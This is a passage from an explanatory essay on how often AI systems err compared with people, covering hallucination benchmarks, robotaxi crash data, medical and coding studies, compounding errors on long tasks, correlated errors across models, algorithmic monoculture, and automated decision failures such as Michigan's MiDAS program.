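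Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers helps only partly. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions along with the scoring rule. The models generally declined more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Some newer benchmarks do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and deducts one point for each wrong answer, with final scores between −100 and 100. At its release in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. Scores have risen quickly since. On the *All evaluations* page of Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led earlier in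 2026, scored 33.

Much of this progress seems to come from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score is 43, so it must answer about 24 per cent wrongly and decline about 9 per cent. When it doesn't answer correctly, then, it gives a wrong answer roughly three times out of four. Artificial Analysis (2025) calls this proportion the hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1 per cent. It declines nearly every question that it doesn't answer correctly, but it probably answers few correctly because it is so small.

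### Cases unlike the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it handles in use. In one form, the mix of cases changes. Suppose the refund agent errs on 0.5 per cent of claims about ordinary goods and 10 per cent of claims about furniture. If furniture made up 2 per cent of its training cases, its overall error rate on those cases was about 0.7 per cent. If furniture later makes up 30 per cent of claims, the overall rate rises to about 3.4 per cent, even though the agent's error rate on each type of claim is unchanged.

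Errors can also arise because the right answer changes after training. If an agent learned a shop's 30-day limit on claims in training and the shop later extends it to 60 days, the agent will wrongly refuse claims that it used to refuse correctly. Testing the agent on cases decided under the old limit would not reveal the problem.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested language models on terms and entities that do not exist. This is one kind of shift, since ordinary text seldom includes questions about what meaningless terms mean. The models hallucinated on 33.4 per cent of questions about the meaning of an invented concept, but on 16.2 per cent of questions about whether it existed. They could often recognise an invented term when asked whether it existed, but a question about meaning presupposes that the term exists, and the models often answered as if it did.

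Hallucination rates varied widely between models, with Gemma 3 at 73.3 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B at 7.3 per cent. These are older open models, so the figures are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. They also don't isolate the effect of shift, because the same models might do badly on real but obscure terms.

### Whether error is inevitable

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, though it accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions cannot be answered. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate".

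Both positions can be right, because they concern different systems. A program that looks up each question in a list of verified answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood, but it is useless for any question not on the list. The dispute is about how much usefulness a system must give up to avoid false statements.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone can't prevent this. The proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can work out a sum it has never seen. The theorem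 therefore applies best to facts that nobody could infer, and those are also the facts on which a model has the most reason to abstain.

To abstain at the right moments, a model has to store which facts it has learned. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) studied how much memory this takes when training included every true fact but the model must distinguish them from far more false claims. They proved that a model that accepts every true fact and a fraction ε of the false claims needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting only one false claim in a hundred takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting only one in a million takes about 19.9.

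A model with too little memory gets the best standard training score by being confident about all the true facts and equally confident about some false ones. With the same memory, it can make fewer false claims only if it rejects more true ones. Guo and Li add that access to an outside database removes the memory limit, so their result is a good reason to let models look things up.

Current models can give fewer false answers without losing many correct ones. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Its correct answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent, but its scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent. Most users would probably prefer this, though a benchmark that counts only correct answers would give the model a lower score. *PhantomBench* found a similar trade-off, as models that abstained more on invented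 concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

Abstaining helps less when somebody has to act. In an article republished by Stuff, a professor of innovation at Binghamton University argues that AI errors may be unavoidable wherever categories overlap. The professor's group used records of more than half a million students at a Mexican university to predict who would finish their degrees on time. The best algorithms were right about 80 per cent of the time. Many students had identical records, yet some finished on time and others didn't. If 80 out of 100 students with identical records finish on time, the best possible prediction is that all of them will, which is wrong for 20 of them.

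Even a system that outperforms every human expert would still make mistakes, because some patients have the same recorded symptoms but different diseases. People would also trust it with more decisions, and more serious ones, so some of its mistakes would have grave consequences.

The strongest objection is that the minimum error comes from limits in the records rather than from the task itself. A blood test may distinguish two patients whose records are identical, and a superhuman system would know which test to order. It could also refer the case to someone else if the answer remained unclear. With enough information, the remaining errors might be too rare to matter.

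The objection refutes any claim that a particular error rate is permanent, but it doesn't show that the rate can fall to zero. Some students fail to graduate on time because of a death or a lost job years after the prediction, which no test could have revealed. Tests also take time, and waiting for one may harm a patient who needs treatment tonight. Overlap alone doesn't support the professor's view that human supervision may always be necessary in medicine, because a doctor with the same records has the same minimum error rate. Supervision helps if the doctor has information that the system lacks.

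## How often AI systems and people err on the same work

A doctor and a machine with the same records face the same minimum error rate, but either can do much worse. To find out whether people or machines err more often, researchers have to give both the same work and count the errors. They have done this, with varying success, for driving, medicine and programming, and the results differ by field.

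### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the error rates of people and AI systems fairly, both must be tested on the same cases. Suppose a shop's clerks err on 0.5 per cent of simple refund claims and 5 per cent of disputed ones, while its AI refund agent errs on 0.8 and 8 per cent. The agent is worse at both. But if 95 per cent of the agent's claims are simple and only half of the clerks' are, the agent's overall error rate is lower, at 1.2 per cent compared with 2.8 per cent for the clerks.

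The error rates of AI systems and people should be measured by the same standard. If an auditor checks every decision an AI agent makes, but only the clerks' decisions that customers complain about, the clerks will seem to make fewer errors. A comparison should also specify which people it covers, since a new recruit and the best clerk in the department err at different rates. It should measure the severity of errors as well as their frequency.

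### Driving

The best evidence of a learning system erring less than people comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. The paper is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that a person would have reported to the police, and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

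The researchers spent most of their effort applying the same standard to self-driving cars and human drivers. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact involving a self-driving car. Human drivers have to report only crashes above a damage threshold, and they leave more than half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For driverless Waymo cars, they answered "yes" or "maybe" in 64 of 372 incidents. Counting all 372 would have given Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

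That judgement is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 203 crashes. They would reach that number only if people reported 139 (45 per cent) of the 308 incidents that the researchers dismissed. Across all companies, police involvement appears in the accounts of only 16 per cent of the dismissed incidents.

Matching the driving conditions was harder. The researchers used the same cities and years and left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, but they had no mileage figures for individual kinds of street. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3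 per cent higher, based on two crashes.

In its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS calculated 1.27 from police records. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Adjusting for this explains the whole difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix (1.95 and 1.33), but in San Francisco it raises 1.27 only to 1.87. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but their advantage in San Francisco is 76 or 90 per cent, depending on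 which is used.

These comparisons measure Waymo cars against average drivers, including drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so they do not show that a Waymo car drives better than a sober, attentive person. Average drivers' older cars seem to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than among all drivers, and 90 per cent less frequent than among drivers of the newest cars with modern safety aids.

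A crash is also an imperfect measure of a driver's errors, since someone else may have caused it. Running into the car in front is a better measure. Waymo's cars did this 91 per cent less often than human drivers, though the figure is based on just two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

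Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile in the IIHS study, partly because 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from several companies and found injuries in 28 per cent of them, but in 44 per cent of those where the car had passengers. The share for human drivers was 66 per cent. Empty cars therefore explain about two fifths of the gap in injuries per crash.

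No one died in the 50 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect only about one fatal crash over that distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence about safety. Waymo's later figures are more informative, implying about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), as described by Jang, compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. Automated vehicles did better in most matched conditions, but they had accidents 5.25 times as often as human-driven ones at dawn or dusk and about twice as often when turning. The sample included cars with only driver assistance, so the result doesn't contradict Waymo's record. But it does show that a system with a good average can still err more than people in some conditions. Robotaxi companies other than Waymo don't publish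 enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates.

### Medicine

In medicine, the comparison has depended on which doctors took part and how old the models were. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4 gave the right answer 52.1 per cent of the time. Expert physicians erred less often, scoring 15.8 per cent higher. Residents, who are still in specialist training, scored only 0.6 per cent higher, so they erred about as often as the models. Newer models have since replaced those in the studies, so the finding is weak evidence about AI in 2026.

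AI systems have outperformed people on some tests. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources had 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

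*First, do NOHARM* (2025) is more useful because it measures how severe errors are. It tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks based on cases that primary care doctors refer to specialists, and assessed what would happen if someone followed the advice directly. The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would miss most of them.

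The work that found severe AI errors in nearly a quarter of cases also included a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Those with AI assistance did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI and scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Many of these systems therefore also outscored the physicians who had no AI, so the severe error rate alone doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than a doctor. The study doesn't show how specialists would have done, and advice on a written case is only part of what a doctor does for a patient.

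### News and programming

Some well-known error rates for AI have no human rate to compare them with. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, and professional journalists assessed the answers (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

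The error rate measured for AI assistants depends on which problems count as errors. The EBU and BBC report at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the assistants' answers about news. Poor sourcing was the most common issue, affecting 31 per cent of answers. The error rate for the same answers falls to 20 per cent if only major accuracy problems count, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*. It rises to 81 per cent if minor problems count too, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

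There are no comparable figures for people answering the same questions, so the study can't show that AI assistants err more often than people. People explaining the news to a friend probably get a good deal wrong too, and they rarely cite sources. The study still gives us a reason to check what AI assistants tell us about the news. Its figures date from 2025, and the assistants were already improving. On questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since a BBC study earlier that year.

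Programming also allows a comparison between people with AI and the same people without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. In early 2025, before the company set a target of doubling output with AI, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company credited AI with writing about 90 per cent of them.

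The researchers measured errors by counting *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts did not rise after the developer started using AI. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers estimate that AI users made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. By this measure, they made more errors in total but fewer per pull request.

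However, people revert a change only if they notice a fault in it, and they were looking less closely than before. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The revert rate could therefore have stayed flat because the code was as good as before, or because it was worse and people caught fewer of the faults.

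The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out quality costs. That reading seems right. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools. Developers chose for themselves when to start using AI.

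### How errors add up over long tasks

The error rates above are per mile, per case or per change, but an agent's task may take hundreds of steps. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
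| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 times out of 100 fails at most tasks of 100 steps if it corrects none of its errors. People also make errors, but they finish projects with thousands of steps because they notice and correct many of them. If the agent corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and it completes 90 per cent of the 100-step tasks instead of 37. An agent that makes as few errors per step as a person can therefore still do worse on the whole task if it corrects fewer of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of current systems.

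METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how reliably they complete long tasks, judging a task's length by how long it takes human experts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% and 80% horizons as the task lengths at which the model is expected to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

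Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time. Its probability of success on a task of length *t* is then e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of (ln 2)/λ, and setting it equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of (ln 1.25)/λ. The ratio of the two is

0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32,

whatever the value of λ. So a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes.

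In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is at most 0.19, well below the 0.32 expected if the failure rate were constant. The model is therefore less reliable on tasks of a few hours than a constant failure rate would predict from its record on longer tasks.

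The mismatch arises mainly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent might last an average of 5 hours before a fatal error on hard tasks and 100 hours on easy ones. If half of the tasks are of each kind, its success rate drops to 80 per cent at 2.4 hours, because it soon starts to fail on the hard tasks, but reaches 50 per cent only at 11.2 hours, because it keeps succeeding at the easy ones. The ratio of the two times is 0.21, close to the one for Mythos Preview, even though the failure rate on each kind of task is constant.

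Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results against the logarithm of the time humans take. This method doesn't assume a constant failure rate. The curve can be steep or shallow, so the ratio can take any value between 0 and 1.

The choice of curve matters to anyone who needs high reliability. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, its 99% horizon would be 14 minutes under a constant failure rate, but about 4 minutes under an S-shaped curve through both published values. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

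The 50% horizon is uncertain as well. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so "at least 16 hours" could mean 17 hours or 60. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails at half of the 16-hour tasks, but this doesn't show whether it errs more often than people. METR usually calculates a task's length from only the attempts in which its human experts succeeded, so the horizon doesn't reflect how often they failed.

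### Whether AI errors resemble human ones

Two workers with the same error rate may make different kinds of mistakes, which affects how easily others can catch them. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human errors are fairly predictable. They cluster at the edges of what a person knows, they increase with fatigue, and a person who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders say language models make mistakes evenly across topics and are just as confident when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, managers can't rely on checking only the difficult cases.

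AI errors seem to follow patterns, contrary to the claim that they are scattered. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on two thirds of METR's medium-length tasks, whereas random failures would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. Severe errors in medical advice were mostly omissions. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In rear-end collisions above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them.

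But the errors often cluster where people would not look for them. Bengio and colleagues say that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture. An employer would not think to test whether a person with that knowledge of science could count. A weaker form of Schneier and Sanders's practical warning therefore still holds. Our sense of which tasks are easy is a poor guide to where a model will fail, but testing can reveal its weak spots.

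Jang also found both kinds of error in one model. He used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify crash reports written by the companies that operated the cars. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only 7. It tended to follow the companies' wording, despite instructions to use only the points of contact. A checker who knows about this consistent bias can correct for it. In another test, Jang made changes to the reports that should have had no effect on whether the crash was serious enough to report to the police, such as renaming the company. The model changed its answer in about 18 per cent of cases, which is much closer to the erratic behaviour that Schneier and Sanders describe. However, they point out that people also answer opinion polls differently when the wording changes, and nobody tested how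 often human readers would change their answers on Jang's altered reports.

The claim about confidence is partly out of date, because some models decline to answer instead of guessing. GPT-5-mini often did so on SimpleQA, though other models still guess. Schneier and Sanders suggested asking a model the same question several times, which would annoy a person. Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5 and removed about two thirds of its wrong answers. In the rest, the model gave the same wrong answer twice, and repeating the question does little to catch such errors.

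## Why one system's errors reach further than one person's

Repeated errors are a bigger problem when a shop lets one model decide every refund, because whatever misleads the model about one claim can mislead it about every similar claim. Three things determine how far a system's errors reach. *Volume* is the number of decisions it makes. *Correlation* is how much its errors tend to occur together. *Speed relative to correction* is how fast it makes errors compared with how fast people can notice and stop them.

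The simplest reason is volume. The refund agent handles so many more requests than a clerk that it can make far more errors even if its error rate is lower. For the same reason, the programmers in He and colleagues' study made more reverts in total although their revert rate stayed flat. A shop that expects about 200 errors a day can hire enough people to deal with the complaints, but it's harder to plan for errors that arrive all at once.

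### When errors come together

Suppose a system makes *n* decisions a day, each with a probability *p* of being wrong. Let *c* be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if an error on one claim has no bearing on another, and 1 if the two always go wrong together. The average number of errors is *np*, whatever the value of *c*. To find how much the number varies from day to day, we add up the variance of each decision, *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of each pair, *cp*(1 − *p*). Each pair counts twice, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so

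variance = *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

The standard deviation is the square root of this, and measures how far the number of errors in a day typically is from the average. The table gives it for the refund agent, with *n* = 20,000 and *p* = 0.01. The last column is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*), the number of independent decisions whose error rate would vary as much as the agent's.

| Correlation *c* | Standard deviation of daily errors | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
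|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 952 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 445 | 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors on the same day raises the standard deviation of the daily error count from 14 to 445. With that correlation, when one decision is wrong, the chance that another that day is also wrong rises from 1 per cent to about 6. An agent would fit these numbers if it made about 136 errors on 49 days out of 50 and about 3,300 on the fiftieth, perhaps because a courier changed its date format overnight.

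A tired clerk may decide several of the day's 80 claims wrongly, but the other 249 clerks carry on as usual. If each clerk's own decisions had the same correlation of 0.05, but the 250 clerks erred independently of one another, the department's standard deviation would be only 31.

The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption, and when copies of one model work on the same question, their errors can be far more correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model. By the formula in the last column, ten such agents are equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten of them trading in a prediction market were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time. The refund agent's claims differ from one another, so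 its errors should be much less correlated.

Correlation between errors matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors, for example when 3,300 complaints reach a department that can handle 300, or when errors repeatedly affect the same people. Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, so if every wrong refusal does the same harm whenever it occurs, the average harm over a year doesn't change either.

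### Different models, the same wrong answers

The shop could have a second model check the first. Suppose each is wrong about 1 per cent of claims. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 2 claims a day. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both will be wrong on about 101, so the second model will miss about half of the first one's errors. The check is therefore more useful when the two models make different errors.

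Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

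Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even if they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

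Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent. If they agree on 79 per cent, then κ = (0.79 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.39. The full version of κ uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ tended to be higher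 among more accurate models.

In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models without access to the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, but a link remained after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also making it less capable.

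More recent studies have reached similar conclusions, though often with models that are now old. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the models' shared flaws. If three excellent forecasters each give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, all three are off by 70 points, even if they all reasoned well. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a group of models may be less diverse than the number of providers suggests.

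Some of the agreement may arise because two unrelated models will both tend to get a hard question wrong. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed results from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. When they accounted for question difficulty in their statistical model, the excess correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

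However, researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were the same type, random forests. The forests' errors seemed uncorrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but the correlation appeared once they added other kinds of model. They say they can't yet tell which explanation is right for the language models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence that difficulty doesn't explain their trend.

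The reason both models wrongly refuse a claim makes little difference to the customer, but it matters to the shop. A checker with different training would help if the models share a flaw, but may not help if the claim is hard for any model.

### Refused everywhere at once

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would.

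A system with a lower error rate can still leave some people worse off. Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to five firms. Recruiters wrongly reject 15 per cent of good applicants, and an algorithm wrongly rejects 10 per cent. If the recruiters decide independently, the applicants receive 750 wrong rejections in total, but the chance that all five firms reject a given applicant is about 1 in 13,000. If all five firms use the algorithm, there are only 500 wrong rejections, but the same 100 people receive all of them and get no offers.

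In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced outcome homogenization, a measure of the extent to which separate systems fail the same individuals. They suspected that systems built from shared components would do this more, and Kim and colleagues' results for models with the same architecture support that suspicion.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to rank real résumés for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Random ranking is a poor ideal, though, because competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable, so some of the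 20 per cent may have deserved their rejections.

The results look better for monoculture in a simulated market where 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs and each can accept only one. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who got jobs liked them better on average, because the favourites could choose among offers from many firms. With a shared model, applying to 30 firms instead of one made applicants only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked them at random. But the firms were less likely to hire the best applicants than when each used a recent model from a different company. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical model of hiring, that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

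These results are reassuring about total welfare when the number of jobs is fixed, because one applicant's loss is another's gain. But if every shop used the same agent to handle refunds, and it wrongly refused everyone with a certain type of receipt, no other customer would get the money.

### Errors that outrun correction

The problem of speed long predates language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", because the machine may finish its task before people understand what it is doing. He thought this was a problem even if people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does.

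Wiener thought an off switch would not solve this, because the operator has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who may have good muscles but can't stand because he gets no information about his body's position. He also described a bottle factory run for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that if we can't intervene in time, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we give the machine is the one we really want.

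How far errors spread here depends on how fast the machine works relative to the people correcting it. A clerk who misunderstands a rule and makes 0.8 errors a day will make 24 errors in 30 working days. The refund agent makes 24 in less than three hours. Monthly reviews of the shop's decisions may be frequent enough to catch the clerk's errors but far too infrequent for the agent's.

The computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* later in 1960 that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage. Samuel was answering the idea that machines have intentions of their own. The bottle factory example doesn't depend on that idea, because the owner gets exactly what he asked for, and Samuel's reply doesn't address speed.

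Companies can limit how far a system's errors spread by slowing it down. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle claims could hold every refusal for a day before telling the customer, or make the agent stop if it refuses far more claims than usual. Such measures give up some of the speed that made the system worth buying, and they work only if somebody has thought of a suitable warning sign in advance.

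### One fault in thousands of cars

Waymo's robotaxis made the same error in both Austin and Atlanta, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects traffic only where that person drives. In the autumn of 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, complained that the cars were illegally driving past stopped school buses. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* cites a CBS News report of 20 incidents in Austin since the start of the school year and at least 6 in Atlanta. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over the fault, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

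The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars make this error more often than people do. To compare them, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how often human drivers pass stopped buses. ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) reported no injuries. Waymo blamed a software issue, which could mean a fault in a trained model or in code written by a programmer.

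### How much is due to automation alone

A system that does not learn can also repeat an error thousands of times. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The program followed fixed "logic trees" that the agency had supplied.

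If MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. It automatically found anyone who didn't answer within 10 or 14 days guilty of fraud. It did the same to anyone who ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that they hadn't given false information on purpose. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person neither appealed nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could garnish their wages.

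The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, reports on its review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the findings in the 40,195 cases the program had decided alone, and 44 per cent in the 22,589 cases the program had passed to an investigator. The 93 per cent error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

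How often MiDAS was wrong also depends on what counts as an error. It was often right that the state had paid people too much, but in most of the reversed cases they had received benefits they weren't entitled to without intending to commit fraud.

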